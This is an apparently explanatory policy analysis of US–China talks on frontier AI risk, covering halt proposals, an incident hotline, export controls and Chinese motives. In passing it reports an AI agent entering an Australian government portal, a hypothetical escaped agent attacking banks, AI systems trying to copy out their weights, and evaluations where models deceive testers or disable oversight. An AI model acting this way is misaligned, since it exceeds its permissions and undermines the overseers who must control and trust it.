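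The response to violations begins with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. States outside the agreement would also face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If these measures failed, coalition members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden project by other means. A coalition led by Washington and Beijing could plausibly do this to a smaller country, but either of them doing it to the other would be far more dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. A more believable penalty for a Chinese violation is that the United States would resume its own development, which only works if Washington discovers the violation early enough.

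MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It believes that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that further progress in AI would make it less effective. It therefore proposes building up to the full agreement in stages.

### The Center for American Progress's five deliverables

The Center for American Progress wanted officials to begin with something much smaller. Before the September 2026 dialogue, it proposed that the United States work toward these five results:

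1. An "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would justify slowing down, kept narrow at first. China's state broadcaster had suggested separating such threats from mere technological competition.
3. A working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations that would compare how each country uses tests and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting.
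4. A joint declaration that research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and on controlling AI is a public good, with a commitment by both countries to publish it.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi that expressed concern about loss of control and committed them to discuss pacing.

None of these is a limit, though the second and third would prepare the way for one. They mostly pass the test that Senator Banks set for small agreements, because the United States would lose little if China did not keep its side. The think tank makes this argument about the fourth, saying that even if only Americans published their safety research, Chinese developers could use it to make models less likely to escape control. It also says that better control techniques give no long-term competitive advantage. That is less convincing, because a company that can make its model follow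 instructions more reliably has a better product to sell, and an army would also value that reliability.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September resembles the red phone, and their plan for another round of talks in November went part of the way toward the third proposal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends a more ambitious use of the dialogue, in which the two governments would write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's capabilities and prepare ways to verify them, so that an agreement would be possible if they later wanted one.

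### If Beijing thinks the risk is small

The shared-interest argument depends on what each government believes about the risk, and Beijing may not agree with the advocates even if they are right about AI. In the example with invented numbers, a government that puts the chance of losing control at zero gains nothing from mutual restraint, and no inspections could deter it from cheating. Such a government might still sign to slow the Americans down, as hawks suspect Beijing would.

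Advocates could try to change Beijing's mind. Noah Smith wrote in September that China needed to be "properly scared". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Americans could greatly influence China by honestly showing what they have observed. The Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident. A briefing would carry little risk if officials left out details that could help an attacker. But Chinese media had already called Amodei's warnings fearmongering, and Chinese officials could easily dismiss a competitor's warning as a tactic.

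Salib would instead rely on leverage, arguing that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such pressure might get a signature from a government that wasn't afraid, but it would not give that government a reason to comply when unobserved. The agreement would therefore depend even more on inspections.

Beijing might also want slower AI for other reasons. MIRI points out that a halt would reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so people could support it even if they weren't worried about loss of control. Many Americans seem to want slower progress for a mixture of reasons. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. But China could deal with unemployment through its own laws, without any promise from Washington. The risk of terrorists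 using a dangerous model is a better basis for an agreement, because either country's companies could supply the model and either country could be the target.

If negotiations broke down and Beijing seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down in the meantime. Hawks would find the effort to slow China familiar, but they would want American developers to go much faster.

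## The case for narrow talks without limits

A third group would hold talks on narrower matters, without capping what either country's companies could build. Officials would discuss the most extreme risks, show each other how their countries test AI models, and warn each other when something went badly wrong.

Scott Singer (2026) made this case in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the day before the May summit in Beijing. He argued that people can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. American models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon.

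Singer would begin with testing. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but AI has few standard tests. Models are also harder to test, because developers keep updating them and users keep discovering new abilities. Officials could compare how they organize "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but he would forbid them to explain how they prompt a model into disclosing sensitive data or to share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. American developers would advise on what was safe to say.

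That distinction may be hard to maintain, because much of a red team's skill is knowing which prompts work. Officials could safely describe how long testing lasts or what result would delay a release. But the more practical the exchange became, the closer they would come to revealing what Singer wants them to withhold.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, want the United States and China to act in "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. Each country would describe its methods and decide for itself what to adopt, without making its safety measures depend on the other's. China could still lie about what it was doing, but the United States would not be relying on a Chinese promise.

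Their agenda covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. It would exclude export controls and Chinese access to the best American models. Officials could discuss how to secure open-source models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards, but should not press China to give them up. Almost all Chinese models are open source, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold China back.

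The Brookings paper is less clear about where the talks should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander write that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come up once the two sides trust each other a little more. But they end by saying that the two sides should not aim even for shared norms.

### Why Singer would not trade chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease export controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. China's delegation pushed for looser controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva. Singer says Washington should reject such a deal now, as it did then.

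He doesn't argue the point at length, but his account of what has changed since 2024 supplies a reason. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said that its results resembled his company's. If Chinese researchers already study these dangers on their own account, Washington has less need to pay them to do it. (One laboratory's work does not show that the Communist Party's leaders are worried.)

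The exchange would also be lopsided. China could keep using the chips after delivery, but Washington would struggle to tell whether a safety promise had changed anything inside a Chinese company. And if Beijing received chips for taking one precaution, it would have reason to withhold the next until it received more.

### Two hawkish versions

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now head of the AI Policy Network, calls himself a skeptic of broad cooperation with China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he proposes a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint above that floor, while the two countries would coordinate below it on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI". He thinks a shared threat can support this coordination "even when there is no trust",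 because a Chinese company's dangerous model threatens Beijing too.

Beall believes that the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some. He bases this on a visit to Beijing, where he met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They complained about export controls, then about restrictions on renting computing power, then about the blacklisting of companies, and after that asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

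Those complaints show that American pressure hurts, but not that it made anyone more worried about runaway AI. People who only wanted the pressure eased would have made the same request. The United States already had chip controls in 2024, so leverage in general cannot explain why talks should go better now. When Beall brought up US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons, one of his hosts replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

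Beall wanted only two things from the Beijing summit: a sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk, and an official on each side with authority to work out the rest. McGuire wants maximum pressure to lead to constraints on AI, while Beall wants the two countries to coordinate on a few dangers while they keep competing.

Senator Jim Banks took a similar position in his May letter to Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other officials. He rejected arms control, citing China's record of deception and the difficulty of monitoring AI. But he called AI a "wholly appropriate" subject for the summit and recommended a "less ambitious, narrower range" of issues.

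An incident channel does fairly well on his test of whether a policy would be worth adopting even if China cheated. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese banks, Washington would want Beijing to know that this was an accident, even if Beijing had never reported one of its own. A warning that exposed an unrepaired flaw in American systems would be harder to justify.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

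By late 2026, US policy was close to this position. In May, Bessent described a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", in Lawder's words. By September, he was also talking about AI that nobody controlled. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss a hotline and seek a common view of dangers such as runaway agents.

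A few days later, the two governments announced what the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither government committed to restricting anything. The announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes, differ slightly on when the next exchange will happen. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November".

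In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected officials to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

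Singer, Beall and Banks could recognize most of their advice in this. MacCarthy and Schonander might be less satisfied. They wanted the talks kept apart from export controls, but the first round was part of trade consultations, and Bessent also handles the trade relationship.

China had favored a broader approach, with ethical guidelines and a leading role for the United Nations. On September 28 a reporter told Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

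### An unfinished hotline

When the leaders announced the incident channel, few details of how it would work were clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what either government should do after an alert.

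The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June shows why the threshold matters. The portal held Medicare statistics, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials might have treated the incident as a minor fault in a test while Chinese officials treated it as an intrusion into a government system. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

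A message alone might not prevent that mistake, because an attacker would also call the attack an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe a warning that came with details it could check, such as the addresses of the servers the agents were using. The two governments would have to agree in advance on which details to send, and the people on the line would need enough technical knowledge to use them within hours.

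Washington also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. Banks asked the administration when companies should have to report to the government. His examples included an AI system trying to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and China stealing them. Washington would be unlikely to report such a theft to Beijing, so the list of incidents that companies report at home could not be used unchanged for the channel.

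Some on the Chinese side wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people involved in the negotiations planned to take up specific problems in November, having had too little time in September. The account called for a common definition of a "major risk" and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also wanted the two countries to decide how to deal with a failure to report. That last demand would make reporting an obligation, and the United States would then need a way to find out about incidents that China had not reported.

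### The November session

It is unclear whether the planned session took place. As of November 17, a day before the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, the two governments had not announced a separate date for it. Officials did hold the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on November 13, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

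The two governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Afterward, in the interview AsiaOne carried, the AI result he highlighted was the understanding on military decisions. He did not describe an agreed definition of an incident or any staff for the line. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

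### What hawks fear from talking

Hawks worry that a dialogue will create pressure for concessions. The complaints Beall heard in Beijing suggest that Chinese officials will keep bringing up export controls even if they aren't on the agenda. Some Democrats also worry about concessions. During the May summit, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An American president who wanted a trade deal might offer chips to get it, and the temptation is greater because Trump and Xi are to meet in December and their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

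So far, the AI talks have not had that effect. The Commerce Department moved against China's use of overseas data centers three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 chip, months before the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue. This suggests hawks have more to fear from the wider trade relationship than from officials discussing tests.

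Talks could also reveal what the United States fears. If American officials kept asking how Chinese companies stop agents from escaping, Beijing could guess that American companies had trouble with it. But much about such problems is already public. As Beall notes, American companies publish evaluations in which their own models try to deceive testers or disable oversight. An incident alert would reveal more, since it might disclose a fault before the developer had fixed it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but expects distrust to hinder even that.

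### What safety advocates find missing

Safety advocates mostly welcome these talks but object to stopping there, because companies in both countries would remain under the same pressure to release models quickly. A laboratory that learned a better test could still skip it if a competitor was about to launch. Abiri also notes in his commentary that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

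The earlier example, with its invented numbers, allows a rough comparison between limits and narrow talks. Suppose that exchanging tests cut the risk of losing control by a fifth. If racing carried a 10 percent risk, the exchange would reduce it to 8 percent and raise the value of an open race from 63 to 64.4. Mutual restraint would be worth 70, but a country that held back while its rival raced in secret would get only 36. If q is the chance that China would cheat without being caught, limits are worth 70 − 34q on average, which is more than 64.4 only when q is below about 16 percent. If racing carried a 40 percent risk, limits would be better than the exchange as long as q was below about 49 percent.

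Someone who thinks the danger is modest and Chinese cheating fairly likely should therefore prefer narrow talks, while someone who fears loss of control much more can accept a good deal of cheating and still prefer limits. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of talks, since nobody has shown that exchanging tests would reduce the risk by close to a fifth.

Narrow talks could also prepare the way for limits, as MacCarthy and Schonander hint, but the two writers expect trust to grow gradually. Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. Even if the governments held a round of talks every two months, as they planned in September, they would meet only three to six times in that period.

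## What Beijing wants from AI risk talks

Whether talks could ever lead to limits depends partly on why China attends them. Hawks often describe AI risk talks as a Chinese strategy to slow American progress. That description combines three claims, which are easier to test separately:

| Claim | What Chinese officials would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown: Beijing wants America to slow down | Propose pauses and encourage Americans who ask for them | Attacking American calls for a slowdown |
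| Chips: Beijing wants export controls eased | Raise the controls at every meeting and make cooperation depend on them | Cooperating without any easing, or turning down chips that Washington offers |
| Disbelief: Beijing does not believe in the risk | Treat the subject as a formality and do little about it at home | Accepting real costs to reduce the risk |

None of these claims implies the others. A government could be afraid of AI and still want more chips. McGuire mostly argues that Beijing wants chips, writing that it sees the dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg are closer to the slowdown claim, because they think China gains from anything that slows everyone else.

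### Geneva, May 2024

Most of the hawks' evidence comes from one meeting. At a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said he believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced of the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

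The experts met on May 14, 2024. Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a delegation from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. A White House statement (2024) lists six bodies on the Chinese side: the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs body, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Chinese summary translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

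The Americans stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy. They also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but didn't say publicly what they meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The Chinese officials called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and, according to their summary, took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments described the talks as constructive but announced no agreement.

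Later accounts are more critical. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says that both sides identified areas of risk that needed further work.

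If the Chinese officials had refused to discuss safety, they probably could not have helped to identify those areas, and the talks would probably not have lasted seven hours. The milder version, in which they heard the Americans out and then changed the subject, seems more likely. McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats leaves out four of the six bodies on the White House's list, although a science ministry can also send someone who knows nothing about testing AI models. The Chinese version comes only from an official summary, which probably would not have recorded a refusal to discuss the agreed topic.

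Bad preparation may explain part of the failure. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the podcast Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). By his account, the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The Chinese summary says that the talks covered AI's risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side, and export controls plainly concerned China. The Commerce Department, which administers those controls, also had people in the room. What the Americans took for a change of subject may have been, to the Chinese, the next item. (Chinese officials seem to have remembered the problem. In July 2026 they were still asking what Washington wanted to discuss in September, partly to decide whom to send.)

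Even so, the Geneva talks support the chips claim much better than the slowdown claim. The Chinese officials played down the danger of runaway AI and asked for fewer restrictions on China. If they had come to slow America down, they would have welcomed American worries about that danger and asked what Washington planned to do about its own companies. Playing down the danger also fits the disbelief claim, at least for 2024. Sullivan says they found talk of loss of control "a bit abstract" because they expected AI to spread through Chinese industry as a set of practical applications.

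Speeding China up and slowing America down have the same effect on the American lead, as hawks could point out, but the two call for different precautions. If Beijing wants chips, American negotiators have to keep export controls out of the bargaining, as McGuire recommends. If it wants America to slow down, negotiators have to be careful about any promise concerning American models, even one unrelated to trade.

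China also had reasons to attend that the hawks' claim doesn't include. On the day of the meeting, the South China Morning Post (2024) quoted Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought Beijing wanted insight, influence and a reputation as a responsible power. A government with those motives would attend, recommend the United Nations and promise little, which is roughly what China did.

### Who has asked for a slowdown

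*MAD problem* reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. At an event in the US Capitol in late April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. A hawk could fairly say that this is just what the slowdown claim predicts. After the September summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026).

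The calls for a slowdown that dominated the debate in 2026 came from Americans. AI company employees signed the July letter, Amodei published his essay in September, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on safety standards. If Beijing had a strategy for slowing the United States, this was its opportunity to praise the signatories or keep quiet.

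Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow AI development. Later that month, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relayed Chinese experts' view that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop both wanted to contain China.

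The slowdown claim could still be true if Beijing wants the United States to slow down alone, since Amodei wanted China to slow down too and asked Washington to tighten chip controls. But attacking Anthropic would be an odd tactic even then, because it is one of the American developers most willing to discuss slowing down. China would benefit if American companies lost a few months, as any follower would, but the evidence that it uses the talks to cause such a delay is weak.

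Sources also disagree about who wanted the talks, so that question doesn't help explain what Beijing wants from them. McGuire says that Beijing has long sought an AI dialogue. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that Washington asked for one because it feared losing its lead. The Los Angeles Times describes alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched in April that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems.

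### Chips that China did not rush to buy

Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China was a fairly direct test of the claim that Beijing talks about AI risk mainly to get chips. If the claim were right, Beijing should have bought them quickly. But Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote after the May 2026 summit that Beijing had so far held up the deal. The comment appeared in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's collection of short comments by specialists.

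In the same collection, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute inside China over the chips. The top AI companies want them, particularly for work that Chinese chips still can't do. Security officials fear dependence on American technology and would accept the chips only as a stopgap. Lee writes that earlier openings were "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing delayed the purchases while the two camps argued.

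Refusing US chips while protesting about export controls can be consistent. If Beijing mainly objects to Washington's ability to cut off its supply, a few approved shipments would not solve that problem. Beijing may also care more about the tools for making its own chips. Either way, hawks who fear that Trump will trade chips for a safety promise are assuming that Beijing wants the chips more than its response to the H200 suggests.

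In September 2026, China joined the dialogue and agreed to the incident channel, though neither government announced any easing of export controls in return. This counts against the strongest version of the chips claim, that China won't cooperate until the controls are lifted. The evidence is limited, because the dialogue took place during trade consultations, where Chinese officials could press for chips in the next session, and because the incident channel required little of China.

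Overall, though, the chips claim has the best support of the three. Chinese officials complained about US export controls in Geneva and again when Beall visited Beijing. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, listed access to technology and the easing of the controls among the issues "China truly cares about". He expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

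### What Chinese leaders mean by control

On July 17, 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". In September China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI. Rao says these included a threat to the country's political regime. The essay fits the Center for American Progress's theory that the party would fear AI as a threat to its own survival. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in August that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. The ministry pointed to China's rules on generative AI, its AI Safety Governance Framework and its work on new laws.

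Such statements predate the American incidents of 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on sources going back to China's 2017 AI development plan, including a speech that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave at Davos in January 2025. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has reason to look for encouraging quotations, but the quotations are public.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways. Chinese scholars writing for foreign readers use the term fairly loosely. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists it as a technical risk alongside "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make, in a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Fudan University's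 *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) groups it with unexpected failures under the label "model failure". An AI system that humans cannot stop is much more serious than a hallucination or an ordinary breakdown.

"Safety" has the same problem, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial US–China talks, says that Chinese policymakers and companies still think of AI safety mainly as a set of existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, the registration of models and rules on content. An official who promises that AI will be "secure and controllable" may therefore be thinking of a chatbot that criticizes the party but that its operator could switch off at once.

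This is changing as companies release agents. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the research group Concordia AI finds Chinese concern has moved from what AI systems say to what they do. That is closer to what American safety advocates worry about, but it still covers much besides loss of control.

Much of the fear in Beijing since April has been about American AI models that China cannot access. Lee writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying them access, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. The Next Web also says that the model China fears most is one it cannot download. In August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that officials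 were anxious about someone using Mythos against their country.

That is a fear of AI under firm American control. It gives Beijing a good reason to want an incident channel and an equally good reason to build its own equivalent of Mythos as fast as it can. Sullivan said in May 2026 that China's sense of urgency had risen since Geneva, but the cause could be either this fear or a fear of losing control of AI. The difference matters a great deal for an agreement on limits, because a government afraid of American hackers would want limits on American models, while one afraid of losing control would have some reason to accept limits on its own.

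### Words and costly actions

Speeches are weak evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, because leaders who weren't worried might give them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the leaders have this fear. If fearful leaders would give a speech like Xi's 90 percent of the time and unworried leaders 70 percent of the time, hearing it should raise the estimate only to 56 percent. Delaying an important model would be stronger evidence. If fearful leaders would do so 30 percent of the time and unworried leaders 3 percent of the time, seeing a delay should raise the estimate from 50 to 91 percent. Seeing no delay should lower it only to 42 percent, because even fearful leaders usually wouldn't order one.

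China's reported actions fall somewhere in between. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to the British and US safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a sign that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for extreme risks, which Singer cites, are another such sign. Concordia AI counted about 60 percent more Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025.

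Chinese research on AI risk takes money and skilled people and has little propaganda value, so at least some people in China probably take the risk seriously. But researchers can believe in a danger that their leaders ignore, and American researchers often complain that their own leaders do this. Running tests and publishing papers also doesn't delay any products.

The companies have done less than the researchers. According to Concordia AI, only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year. *MAD problem* notes that the documents released with DeepSeek's V4 left out safeguards common in American laboratories. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated concern is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad".

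There may be more sympathetic explanations. Chinese developers may think their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, or may lack the money and time to test them properly. In the Los Angeles Times, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares OpenAI, valued at close to $800 billion, with leading Chinese companies worth about $20 billion on the stock market. A company with so much less money than its rivals will spend what it has on improving its model.

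Holding back a strong open-source model would be better evidence. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Xi's July speech promoted openness alongside control. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts read the passage on control as a hint that Beijing might restrict such models if security problems arose. If Beijing stopped a release because a model had failed a test for escaping human control, the claim that Beijing doesn't believe in the risk would be very hard to defend. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for agents while speeding up their development, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

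The disbelief claim fit the Geneva talks fairly well, but it is too strong for 2026. Some Chinese institutions study loss of control seriously and Chinese leaders now mention it, though nothing they have done suggests that they would give up much capability to avoid it. A government in the earlier example, which used invented numbers, would behave this way if it put the risk at around 10 percent. It would gain from mutual limits but would still break them if nobody checked.

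### How American safety talk looks from Beijing

On August 30, shortly before the first dialogue under Trump, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) published a long attack on Anthropic. Bloomberg describes the account as one that often signals official thinking. The post asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. It also set two conditions for substantive talks:

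- The parties must jointly draw a line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition".
- The United States must first prove that its rules bind its own companies. It should investigate them, make public the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms" (apparently the ways their products identify users), and submit them to audits by third parties.

In a post, the Center for American Progress wanted officials to start by seeking a shared line between security and competition. That is a reasonable request, but Beijing could use such a line to argue that export controls on chips belong on the competition side. The post also suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. That offer would go well beyond the present dialogue if officials repeated it in talks.

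The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of the condition about its own companies. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. This reading is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and come from a single state's law, and nothing on the list deals with the companies' identification mechanisms. The federal framework for testing models is also secret, so Beijing can't easily tell how tightly it binds American companies.

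Both conditions reflect a suspicion that American safety talk is meant to hold China back. The post said that "the 'control' proposed by the US" would make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". Xi made a milder version of the point in July when he warned against "overstretching the national security concept". Tong Zhao adds that memories of the 19th-century unequal treaties make Chinese officials wary of any deal that might lock their country into second place.

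Chinese writers find much of their evidence in what Americans publish. Scholars at Fudan University pointed out that on May 14, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic released a paper on AI leadership in 2028. The paper argues that responsibility for the most advanced AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes it as a lobbying document designed to weaken competitors. Another analysis from Fudan University noted that Anthropic's call for a slowdown closely coincided with its preparations to sell shares to the public. McGuire's plan to combine a safety dialogue with maximum pressure was also public, and Fudan's scholars summarized it for their readers within a week.

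The suspicion is partly right, since Amodei and McGuire both openly want a longer American lead. But their warnings could still be true, and Anthropic has published embarrassing evidence about its own models. Not everyone in China reads the warnings as a trick. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) criticizes Washington's obsession with winning but also insists that a winner would still face AI's dangers.

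Each government has given the other grounds for suspicion. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that mistrust is spreading to AI safety. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. After a Chinese government database labeled a flaw in Claude an implanted backdoor, Alibaba banned its employees from using the model. Each step may have had a sound technical reason, but each also hurt a foreign competitor, so outsiders can't easily tell whether technical concerns or competition mattered more.

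Washington could answer Beijing's demand that rules bind a country's own companies by offering to publish its testing framework if China required all ten of its leading developers to report their safety results. Neither government would have to give up computing power or admit inspectors. If Beijing refused even this, it would be harder to believe that American hypocrisy was the obstacle.

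## The nuclear launch statement as a test

Beijing's motives are hard to judge from speeches, but the US and China have made one commitment about AI that is old enough to examine. On November 16, 2024, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who helped negotiate the statement, treats it as a foundation for further agreements, but McGuire thinks we can learn very little about such agreements from it.

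### One sentence, published separately

Each government published its own account of the 90-minute meeting, and the leaders did not sign a joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." and stressed that the two countries should consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found that readout much like the previous year's, apart from the nuclear sentence.

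China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), used the same English words about nuclear weapons and nearly the same ones about military AI. But the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of Xinhua, the state news agency, puts the nuclear clause at the end of a sentence on AI governance and omits both the line on military AI and the need to address AI's risks. This may just be editing, since the ministry soon published the fuller version.

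In both English accounts, the clause about nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. The link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Sullivan (2024), who told reporters in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* that it concerned AI and nuclear doctrine. Read literally, the clause would also rule out an automatic launch system made from simple electronics.

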